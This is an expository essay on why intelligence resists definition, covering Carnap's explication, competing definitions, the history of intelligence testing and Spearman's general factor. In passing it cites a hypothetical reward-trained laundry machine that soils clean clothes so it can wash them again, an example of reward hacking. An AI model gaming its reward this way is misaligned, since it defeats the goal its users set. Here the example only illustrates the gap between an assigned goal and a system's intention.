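# Defining and Measuring Intelligence: Why the Concept Resists Definition, and Measures That Compare Outcomes with Intentions

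## What should a definition of intelligence do?

In everyday speech, intelligence is the mental capacity behind reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists have tried to reproduce it in machines since the middle of the twentieth century. These fields have never agreed on a definition, or on exactly what intelligence tests measure. One family of proposals, which can be called outcome–intention match, rates a system by how well the outcome it achieves satisfies the goal it was pursuing. Other proposals use test results, speed of learning or the ability to predict. Choosing among them requires a standard for judging definitions.

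An AI system might prove theorems that most mathematicians find hard, yet put out five forks when asked to set a table for six. One person might call it intelligent because of the theorems, while another says that nothing intelligent would make such a mistake with the forks. Both already know what the system can and cannot do, so more observation will not settle their disagreement, which is about the concept of intelligence. Neither is misusing the word. Among people, anyone who can do advanced mathematics can also count forks, so nobody had to decide which ability the word referred to. Joseph Chen (2026) describes the general problem in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, observing that some AI systems do better on complex problems than on simple ones, which is unlikely to happen with a human being.

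### Dictionaries, procedures and replacements

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang separates dictionary definitions, which summarise how people use a word, from working definitions, which state how a researcher proposes to use it. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition has two parts, being able to "understand and learn well" and reaching judgments by reasoning. Chen objects that "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence", and that "learn well" means different things for different learners. For the system that miscounts forks, a dictionary can do little more than record that people disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

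An operational definition identifies a property with whatever a stated procedure measures. The best-known example in this field is the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. Under this definition, anyone who can take the test has a definite level of intelligence. But the definition doesn't cover infants, animals or people who cannot read, and few would conclude that they have no intelligence.

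In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different procedure he called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that better serves some theoretical purpose. Georg Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) divides the procedure into two steps. The researcher first clarifies which use of the old word is at issue, mostly by listing cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not. The researcher then introduces the replacement and states the rules for using it.

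It is easy to skip the clarifying step and argue over a word that each side uses differently, as Carnap found in his own subject, probability. Scholars had long attacked one another's definitions of it, and Carnap concluded that many of them were defining different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, others meant how often an event occurs in the long run, and no broader concept covered both. The quarrel over the forks may have a similar cause, if one speaker means the hardest thing a system can do and the other means how dependably it handles ordinary tasks.

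### Carnap's four criteria

Since the everyday concept is vague, no fact about it makes one replacement for it correct and the rest wrong. Carnap thought we should ask whether a replacement is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. He judged replacements by four criteria, all matters of degree: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

Carnap's standard example is *fish*. The everyday concept once covered, roughly, the animals that live in the sea, including whales and seals, and it worked well for fishmongers. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *piscis* and which Brun, simplifying, gives as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept is similar enough to the old one, because it still covers herring and cod and can replace *fish* in most sentences. It is more exact, because "cold-blooded" and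 "vertebrate" already have settled meanings in biology. It is also more fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps scientists state more general laws. More generalizations hold for all cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates than for everything that swims, and biologists were willing to exclude whales to gain them. Carnap's fourth criterion, simplicity, matters only when scientists are choosing between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

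A definition can score high on some criteria and still be useless. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which would be simple and exact but would have nothing to do with intelligence.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the whole method, arguing that someone who replaces a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap recounts. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a clearer question is all one could want. His answer works better for fish than for intelligence. The fishmonger keeps the old word and loses nothing when zoologists adopt a new one. But a minister who wants to know whether a machine is more intelligent than the civil servants it might replace is using the word in its ordinary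 sense. A researcher who answers in a new sense should show the minister that the two senses agree where it matters, so similarity to the ordinary concept is more important here than it was in zoology.

### Wang's and Chen's use of the criteria

For Wang, similarity rules out definitions that are too narrow or too broad. A definition that did not fit an ordinary human being would describe something other than intelligence. One that depended on human biology or history would exclude machine and animal intelligence from the start, and one broad enough to include a list-sorting program would be empty. For exactness, he rejects definitions that rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", since those words are just as hard to define. He adds that if intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should help researchers determine the degree. A fruitful definition, in his view, gives researchers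 a target by separating the features of the human mind that a machine must reproduce from those it can do without. He values simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use.

These demands conflict, and Wang admits that there is no neutral way to resolve this. The final judgment is a weighted sum, and each researcher sets the weights, so two people can accept all four criteria, agree on how every definition scores, and still choose different definitions.

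Wang also offers a notation for what the definitions disagree about. Over time, any agent, human or machine, has sequences of percepts *P* (what it takes in), internal states *S* and actions *A*. A definition of artificial intelligence specifies which parts of a machine's record must resemble a human's. Brain modellers want all three to be similar. In Alan Turing's imitation game, where a machine succeeds if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, only *P* and *A* matter. Wang himself compares the function *F* that turns a whole history of percepts into a whole history of actions, *A* = *F*(*P*). A machine with a very unhuman history could act very unlike a human and still be intelligent, so long as its *F* resembled ours.

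Wang accordingly defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. The system must be finite, work under time pressure, and be open to tasks that nobody foresaw. By this definition, conventional programs have no intelligence, however many problems they solve. Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. His definition therefore conflicts with every measure that scores results. Under it, an agent isn't marked down for bad luck, but testing is harder because attempts are harder to observe than results.

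Chen adopts Carnap's list for the narrower purpose of comparing people and AI systems fairly. He therefore checks whether the key words of a definition mean the same thing for both. "Memory" fails this check because one can add memory to a computer but not to a person. He also judges a definition's fruitfulness by whether researchers can test it at reasonable cost and whether a subject that does better in the test is likely to do better in similar situations outside it. He then compares six definitions.

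| Intelligence as | What Chen counts in its favour | What he counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test score | Established tests, with a strong link to school achievement | Developers can train a system for the test; many subjects cannot take it |
| Solving complex problems | Close to how AI researchers already measure progress | "Complex" has no fixed meaning; unclear whether depth or breadth counts for more |
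| Optimising rewards | Simple, and productive in machine learning | The same reward matters differently to a person and a machine |
| Adapting to the environment | Leaves room for animals and machines | So broad that viruses and tardigrades might qualify |
| Learning efficiently | Credits the learner and not the volume of training data | Children often learn better than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
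| Predicting | Easy to test, and fits well with the other definitions | A weather forecasting system would count as intelligent |

Chen places Wang's definition under adaptation, along with universal intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Some of his verdicts are less firm than others. For instance, he complains that reward optimisation favours greedy agents over patient ones, such as the child who takes one marshmallow now over the child who waits for more. This is true only if the tester scores each moment separately, since the patient child has more marshmallows at the end. Chen recognises this and makes a better objection, that the tester cannot tell from the final count whether the child foresaw the gain or got it by chance.

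Chen comes closest to accepting prediction as the definition of intelligence, but finds it incomplete. If intelligence were prediction alone, two people who foresee rain would be equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. The benefit has to come from the prediction, so a lucky gain does not count.

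The problem is the word "benefit". Chen gives the example of an animal that licks its wound. An observer who thinks licking speeds healing will consider the behaviour intelligent, while one who thinks it causes infection will not. He replies that the everyday concept already contains subjective elements such as beliefs and desires. This is a fair point about similarity, but it concedes that the definition is much less exact, because two testers who disagree about what is good for a subject will give it different scores. Chen defends the definition's exactness by arguing that it matches human prediction more closely than its rivals do, but this is a second argument from similarity. A stated goal against which to judge the benefit would help.

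### From a definition to a number

Chen sketches a test that shows what stating a goal involves. A robot does the laundry in a simulated world, where the experimenters control the weather, the reliability of the forecast and the amount of washing. They ask the robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and at the end they check how wet the clothes are. The robot is the agent, a system that receives information and acts on its surroundings. Its environment is everything it receives information from and acts on, including the washing and the weather. The outcome is the state that results from its actions, here how wet the clothes are.

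The experimenters want dry clothes. This is the assigned goal, meaning the goal that a tester, user or designer sets for a system. A system's intention is the goal it actually acts on, which can differ from the assigned goal. The word "intention" here implies nothing about consciousness. Chen describes another laundry machine, trained to earn reward by cleaning dirty clothes, which might soil clean clothes so that it can wash them again. It does badly at the assigned goal of clean laundry but very well at the goal of washing as much as possible. People also diverge from their instructions. For example, a volunteer given a puzzle game may play for enjoyment while the experimenter records the score.

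Intelligence is a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers infer it from several measurements. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure, and this can depend on who or what takes the test. Wang uses IQ tests to explain why. People start out with fairly similar problem-solving abilities, so a person who solves more problems has probably learned better, and the test indirectly measures learning ability. But engineers can build a computer that passes the test and does nothing else, and its score would not indicate learning ability. A strict operational definition rules out this objection because it defines intelligence as whatever the test measures.

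The numbers from a valid test may still carry less information than they seem to. Carnap distinguished concepts that classify ("warm"), concepts that compare ("warmer than") and concepts that assign quantities ("25 degrees centigrade"). Numerals can be assigned without measuring a quantity. Places in a race give only the order of the runners, and the gap between first and second may be a fraction of a second while the gap between second and third is a minute. This is an ordinal scale, and any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well, such as changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 50. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the property. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Only relabellings of the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, preserve both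 the order and the equality of differences.

An IQ score describes how a person performed on a test relative to other people. A test-maker compares the person's raw score *x* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a large human sample, and by the usual convention reports 100 + 15(*x* − μ)/σ. If scores follow the bell curve, someone with an IQ of 115 scores higher than about 84 per cent of people, and someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98 per cent. These percentages do not establish that the difference in intelligence between 100 and 115 is the same as that between 115 and 130. The doubt is greater for machines, which were not part of the sample. Chen remarks that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a major advance for an AI system even though it looks trivial on the human scale.

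A tester needs only an ordinal scale to say that one system outranks another, but needs an interval scale to say that AI improved twice as much this year as last. Even a precise scale can turn out to be useless. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped the concept when they failed to find the laws they had hoped would connect it with other quantities.

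## Why have experts not agreed on a definition?

Researchers were measuring intelligence before they had agreed on what it was. In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton measured people's reaction times, the sharpness of their senses and the size of their heads. He reasoned that the mind gets its material through the senses, so someone who can detect finer differences has more to think with. These measurements were poor at identifying the people whom others considered clever. Terman wrote in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921) that a person of very low ability may see, hear, react to a signal and balance a bicycle about as well as a genius, who is far ahead only in harder work, such as extracting meaning.

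Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence test in France in 1905 to identify children who would have difficulty with ordinary school lessons. They chose everyday mental tasks that did not depend on a particular syllabus and that children get better at as they grow, and arranged them from easy to hard. Binet thought that success on these tasks came from judgement, or good sense, and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes the passage in which he says so. But the test could identify these children whether or not he was right. A teacher who thought that intelligence was mostly memory could have used the same tasks, and would have been satisfied if the low scorers were the children who later struggled in class.

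### Two symposia

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they thought intelligence was, how group tests could best measure it, and what research should come next. Fourteen answered the first question, according to *The Concept of Intelligence in Psychology and Philosophy* (Lanz, 2000). Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Stephen Colvin as the capacity to learn, Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations, and Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Others included the knowledge a person already has, or listed separate faculties such as perception, memory and imagination.

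Some of these answers are more alike than they appear. Colvin thought an existing definition, general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, was slightly too narrow because it stressed problem-solving and so neglected animals that learn only by trial and error. He thought adaptation to the environment in general was too broad, since it would include the instinctive behaviour of ants, bees and wasps. He settled on learning, which he admitted was substantially the same idea as the first definition. His objections concerned animals and would not have changed how he ranked a class of schoolchildren. *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, an encyclopedia article, likewise treats the answers of 1921 as largely supplementing one another.

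Edward Thorndike's answer was harder to reconcile with the rest. He defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact", but doubted that any single power lay behind a test score. He wrote that the child who is best out of a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and that scores on different tasks never correlate perfectly. He judged a score by what it could predict. For a twelve-year-old American boy with ordinary opportunities, it would predict book-learning rather accurately, how well he would think about crops or machines less accurately, and how he would deal with people perhaps less accurately still.

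Two years later Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, he meant this as a starting point. He admitted that the definition was narrow, but thought any rigorous discussion of the tests had to begin there. Used this way, the definition only identifies the scores under discussion. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman had already advised psychologists not to go further and define intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular scale. Many later psychologists knew only Boring's slogan. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, dismiss it as empty and circular, and add that some investigators still use it.

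Sternberg and Detterman (1986), in *What is Intelligence?*, asked a new group of two dozen experts the questions from 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman report that learning and adaptation were again prominent in the answers. The main addition was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking, although Aristotle had already connected intelligence with knowing oneself. The answers varied widely. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, describe a framework of 55 categories and combinations of categories for classifying 24 definitions. Some contributors started from biology, others from motivation or the demands of a person's surroundings. Anne Anastasi located intelligence in behaviour rather than in the individual.

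The lists from the 1921 and 1986 symposia share their most prominent themes, learning and adaptation. But Jensen (1987), in *Psychometric g as a Focus of Concerted Research Effort*, compared the experts within each group and found scarcely more consensus in 1986 than in 1921, and Urbina and Dillon suspect that opinions had moved further apart. These findings are compatible, because many experts can mention learning while each adds something that the others leave out. Asking 24 specialists for their own conceptions of intelligence also encouraged variety.

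### Statements that many experts could accept

In the 1990s psychologists tried the opposite method, writing one text and seeing who would accept it. In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* published "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", in which the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, this definition has since won widespread though not unanimous agreement among experts.

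The signatures are weaker evidence. Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 (about 40 per cent) signed and 48 explicitly refused. The statement also covered much more than a definition. Gottfredson had written it in answer to critics of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, and it defended the book's claim that racial differences in average IQ might be partly genetic, a view mainstream science now considers discredited. A psychologist could have agreed with the definition and refused to sign because of the rest.

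In 1996 the American Psychological Association issued *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*, a report by Ulric Neisser and ten colleagues, including Sternberg. They wrote that people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt effectively to the environment, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. Most of these abilities also appear in Gottfredson's statement, but her signatories attributed them all to one very general capability. Neisser and his colleagues instead described concepts of intelligence as attempts to organise the differences between people, and said that no such concept had answered all the important questions or won universal assent. Experts could therefore largely agree on which abilities to list without agreeing that a single capability lay behind them.

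Legg and Hutter took a third approach. They collected some 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers, and looked for common features. The definitions often described intelligence as a property an agent has as it interacts with its environment, related it to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and made it depend on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments.

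This is more agreement than the symposia found, but some of it comes from interpretation. Legg and Hutter partly concede this when they write that many definitions, "suitably interpreted", amount to the same thing. The word "goal" appears in nine of their 18 definitions by AI researchers but in only two of the 35 by psychologists, although three more of the psychologists mention an end, an objective or acting purposefully. It appears in none of the 18 definitions they took from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, which are mostly about learning, understanding and reasoning. Finding a goal in those requires assuming that learning and understanding count as intelligence because they help people get what they want. That may be true, but a psychologist can define intelligence as the ability to think abstractly without making that assumption.

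### One word for several properties

Carnap found that scholars who disagreed about probability were often defining different things, and something similar has happened with intelligence. The psychologist Donald Hebb distinguished Intelligence A, a person's innate potential, from Intelligence B, the functioning of the brain after it has developed. Psychologists added Intelligence C, performance on conventional tests. A child who grows up without books might have a high A, a middling B and a low C. Two experts who discussed this child's intelligence without saying which kind they meant would seem to contradict each other, even if both were right.

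McNemar (1964) observed that tests of general intelligence built on differing definitions correlate about as highly as their reliabilities permit. A test's reliability is, roughly, how well its scores would agree if the test were repeated. Random error limits the correlation between two tests to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If these are 0.90 and 0.80, the limit is √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85, even if both tests measure exactly the same thing. If the definitions described different properties, one would expect the tests to rank people differently. Since real tests came close to their limits, McNemar concluded that they measured the same function and that definitions could be "more confusing than enlightening".

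McNemar and Thorndike can both be right. Thorndike was comparing single tasks, such as arithmetic and puzzles, while a test of general intelligence mixes many tasks, and two broad mixtures are likely to resemble each other whatever theory their makers hold. A high correlation shows only that two properties go together in the people tested. They may not go together elsewhere. The machine that could not set a table, for example, had mathematical ability but could not count forks. The variety of properties therefore explains much of the disagreement, and McNemar's finding explains why psychologists who tested people could mostly ignore that variety. It is still puzzling that experts kept competing for one word when they could have given each property its own label.

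### Praise and description

Experts may compete to define intelligence partly because the word carries approval. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a thick concept, a philosophical term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. To call a plan intelligent is to say something about how the planner arrived at it and also to approve of it. Anyone who defines the word therefore decides which abilities deserve approval. In 1921, Terman repeated the German psychologist Ernst Meumann's objection that defining intelligence as adaptability gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. A swindler and a doctor may adapt equally well to a new town, so a psychologist who wants to rank them needs some standard besides adaptation.

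Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, show that experts choose different standards. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* reproduces, requires a system to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's standard is a machine that could enter an average American home and make coffee. A system might be able to run a company but not make the coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that whether this failure matters depends on which tasks one thinks valuable.

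They go further and say that we lack a consensus definition because values conflict. This is too strong as a general explanation. Colvin's argument about wasps concerned the difference between instinct and learning, a question with no moral or political stakes. Values also don't always prevent agreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give health as another thick concept, yet doctors agree that a broken leg is a health problem and on how to set it.

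In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that competent users will disagree indefinitely about how to apply them correctly, for reasons other than confusion. Democracy was among his examples. Calling something democratic praises it, and the word covers several things, such as free elections, wide participation and equality among citizens. One party gives most weight to elections and another to equality. Each knows that the other disagrees and uses the word to defend its own position. New circumstances can also lead either party to revise its view. Gallie added that the rivals must all claim to be continuing the same original achievement, or exemplar. Otherwise, there would be little reason to think that they were arguing over the same concept.

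Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this account to AGI, arguing that intelligence is evaluative, internally complex and open to revision, and that rival parties recognise that they are contesting it. The preprint leaves open whether they share an exemplar. It then tests the claim that current generative AI is already AGI, because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against competing kinds of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Three other kinds did not, including those that compare a system's whole profile of abilities with a person's and those that measure how efficiently it learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A sixth position rejects the question because it holds that AGI is not a useful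 yes-or-no category. Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are provisional. But the exercise shows how people can agree about what a system did and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Aguilera Briones draws on Gallie to predict that evidence about capabilities alone will not settle the dispute. A partial fit with Gallie's conditions is weak support for that prediction, particularly when the condition in doubt is the shared exemplar. An ordinary human adult might serve as the exemplar, since Wang and many others insist that a definition must fit such a person. But then the disputants would have a common case to reason from, which could bring them closer. Evidence could also end the practical dispute even if the definitions still differed. A system that ran a company, made coffee and learned new skills as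 efficiently as a person would satisfy nearly everyone, and they would no longer need to agree on which achievement mattered.

### What different cultures value

If intelligence is partly a term of praise, societies that admire different qualities should define it differently, and Sternberg and Kaufman review evidence that they do. Chewa adults in Zambia emphasise social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships. Chinese students in one study considered memory for facts important to intelligence, while Australian students thought it trivial. In a Kenyan village where many children have parasitic infections, adults see an advantage in knowing which herbal medicines to take, and no standard IQ test measures this knowledge.

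Such differences can affect who does well at school. In San Jose, California, Latino parents tended to emphasise social competence, while Anglo and Asian parents and the teachers emphasised cognitive skills. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' conception of intelligence, the better its children performed, with no exceptions among the groups. Sternberg and Kaufman infer that teachers rewarded children whose upbringing matched their own ideas of intelligence. The ranking is consistent with that, but a correlation among a few groups cannot rule out other causes.

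Some of this disagreement may come from translation. If *ngware* means prudence, English speakers and Zimbabweans may be naming two different qualities rather than disagreeing about one. Differences in method also matter. Two studies of Chinese conceptions of intelligence found quite different sets of factors, one including interpersonal intelligence and the other rote memory.

Experts from the same culture also disagree, so culture cannot be the main reason for the disagreement. Thorndike, Terman, Colvin and Pintner all worked at American universities in 1921, and they defined intelligence in four different ways. Colvin even shared the suspicion of quick thinking that Sternberg and Kaufman report from other cultures. He wanted tests in which speed was relatively unimportant, so that people who think carefully but "sometimes ponderously" could show their ability.

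### Tests before theory

Urbina and Dillon attribute the disagreement to Binet and Simon having produced a working test before scientists had given much attention to the concept of intelligence. The limitations of existing tests then shaped research into what intelligence was. Many psychologists worked as though Boring's slogan, that intelligence is what the tests test, were true, largely because they had few alternatives. Colvin noticed this in 1921. Test-makers filled their tests with vocabulary, arithmetic and general information, which require little ingenuity. This made sense only if what children have learned shows how well they can learn, so Colvin thought the test-makers had accepted his own definition of intelligence in practice, if not in theory.

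Experts had little need to agree on a definition of intelligence because they already had useful tests, which helps explain why the disagreement lasted so long. Although the field had no agreed definition, Snyderman and Rothman's *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* found that experts on the whole thought the tests adequately measured most of the important elements of intelligence. They also thought the tests were somewhat biased by race and social class.

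The success of intelligence tests does not explain how the disagreement began, because people who have never seen a test also have trouble saying what intelligence is. Thorndike (1920) imagined a conversation in which one man calls it thought-power and another asks what thought-power is. A third says it is the ability to learn, and then has to explain what is to be learned. AI researchers had no equivalent of Binet's scale, yet their 18 definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection range from solving hard problems to "getting better over time". The disagreement probably began mainly because the word covers many different properties. People had a reason to continue it because "intelligent" is a compliment, and a successful test made it easy for psychologists to do so.

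### The comparison with temperature

Neisser and his colleagues thought the lack of a fully agreed definition was no cause for dismay, since scientific research rarely begins with one. Temperature is the usual example. People could tell hot from cold long before they could explain the difference, much as they ranked acquaintances by intelligence before Binet. In the early seventeenth century, experimenters built glass tubes in which a liquid moved as the air inside warmed or cooled. Eighteenth-century thermometer makers added numbers by marking two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and dividing the space between them into equal steps.

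An alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer that agree at 0 and 100 degrees disagree in between. When the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol may stand at about 44. Nobody had a known true temperature to check them against. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type and distrusted any type whose thermometers disagreed. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that was based on the theory of heat engines and did not depend on any particular liquid. By then, physicists had been measuring temperature for about two centuries, and they could not have developed the theory without those measurements.

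The comparison refutes the claim that the early testers had no right to measure intelligence until they had defined it, and it makes Boring's starting point look reasonable. McNemar's argument from correlations also resembles Regnault's method, because both men checked instruments against each other when they had nothing better to check them against. James Flynn defends measurement on similar grounds in *Can we define Intelligence?* by Haier, Flynn and Sternberg (2016). Jensen had given up on the concept of intelligence for lack of consensus, and wanted researchers to concentrate on *g*, a statistical summary of what scores on different tests have in common. Flynn replies that intelligence needs to be defined on two levels, and that scientific theories do need mathematically measured concepts so that researchers can check, for example, whether IQ scores predict achievement at school.

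Agreement between instruments does not show what they measure. Early thermometers were glass tubes open to the air, so they responded to atmospheric pressure as well as to heat. Two of them side by side would have risen and fallen together and both been wrong. Two intelligence tests might also agree because both reward good schooling. Physicists solved this problem by sealing the tubes and, eventually, by finding laws that connected temperature with pressure, volume and work. Psychologists have useful predictions, such as Thorndike's about book-learning, but no comparable laws for working out what a correct test should read. They also have no fixed reference point like the freezing point of water, since an IQ of 100 is only the average of the people the test-maker sampled.

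Physicists also had an easier time redefining "temperature". Nobody objected when their definition departed from what a hand feels, and people rarely take a temperature reading as an insult. Humphreys (1994) notes that psychologists share more of their vocabulary with lawyers, theologians and the general public than other scientists do. He redefined "intelligence" for scientific purposes and refused to shape psychological theory to fit the word's everyday meaning. He was entitled to do so, but schools and employers who use the resulting scores will probably keep reading them in the everyday sense.

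Finally, a thermometer works in soup, in molten wax or under a patient's tongue, but an intelligence test suits a much narrower range of subjects. Colvin wrote that all mental testing assumes that those who take a test have had a common opportunity to learn what it covers. Children in the same school roughly meet that condition, but the village child who knows herbal medicine and a machine trained on the answers do not.

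## Is human intelligence a single quantity?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is usually better than average at picturing how a shape would look upside down. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations between different mental tests are positive, the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, mention hundreds of studies that found it and suggest that it may be the most replicated result in psychology.

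The main reason for thinking that intelligence might be one quantity is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. If people who are good with words were no better than anyone else with shapes, a single score for both would have little appeal.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to infer a general factor from these correlations. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he described testing the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, one at a time, in his house nearby. The children had to say which of two notes was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He compared their results with rankings of their cleverness in school and their common sense outside it.

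On average, the sensory tests correlated with the rankings of intelligence at only 0.38. Spearman thought that error had lowered this figure. As McNemar's argument showed, random error limits how highly two tests can correlate. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the highest one that error would allow. The rankings of intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so he calculated 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), which is slightly more than 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and after averaging this result with those of other methods he settled on 1.00. He concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was the same as what the rankings of intelligence had in common. The calculation treats everything peculiar to hearing, sight or touch as error, so it doesn't show that a child with a good ear will be clever.

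Spearman found a second pattern at a preparatory school, among boys taking music lessons. Their marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with telling notes apart and 0.63 with musical talent. The correlations for the other subjects fell in nearly the same order. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and argued that it would appear if all the subjects drew on one common function to different degrees.

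### Four tests and one factor

A small example shows why one factor would produce this pattern. Suppose that everyone's score on each test is the sum of a general part, *g*, and a part specific to that test. If test-makers put all scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ

λᵢ is the test's *g* loading, its correlation with *g*. The specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, four tests might have loadings of 0.8 (vocabulary), 0.7 (arithmetic), 0.6 (mental rotation) and 0.5 (memory for digits).

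| Pair of tests | Loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and rotation | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and digits | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic and rotation | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic and digits | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Rotation and digits | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168. The products must be equal because each multiplies the same four loadings. Spearman later made this a formal check by calculating the differences between such products, called tetrad differences, and seeing whether they were close to zero.

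A researcher who has only the correlations can work backwards to the loadings. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 is 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in test scores that *g* accounts for: 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic, 36 for rotation and 25 for digits. The average is about 44 per cent, which is within the 40 to 50 per cent that Kovacs and Conway give as the usual figure for large and varied sets of tests. Even on the reading most favourable to *g*, at least half of the variation in test scores comes from something else.

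Spearman's own data fit the pattern unevenly. For classics, French, English and music, the three products are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. For classics, French, mathematics and telling notes apart, they are 0.37, 0.46 and 0.44. These figures come from only 22 boys. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be off by 0.15 or more, so neither the good fit nor the poor one is strong evidence.

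### Many small abilities

Larger samples would not have settled what causes the pattern. Kovacs and Conway point out that a researcher can always extract a general factor from a set of correlations that are all positive, so the existence of *g* as a statistic adds no information beyond the positive manifold. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the equal products can arise without any single cause, although they look like stronger evidence for one because positive correlations alone do not guarantee them.

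Thomson imagined that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Suppose there are 100 bonds, and that having one makes a person no more likely to have any other. A vocabulary test uses 64 of them, an arithmetic test 49, a mental rotation test 36 and a test of memory for digits 25.

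By chance, vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 100 bonds, or 31.36. The correlation between two tests is the number of bonds they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use. Here that is 31.36/√(64 × 49), or 0.56. In general, tests that use proportions *p* and *q* of the bonds correlate at √(*pq*), which also gives exactly the correlations in the table for the other five pairs. The products are again all 0.168, although the calculation doesn't assume any general ability.

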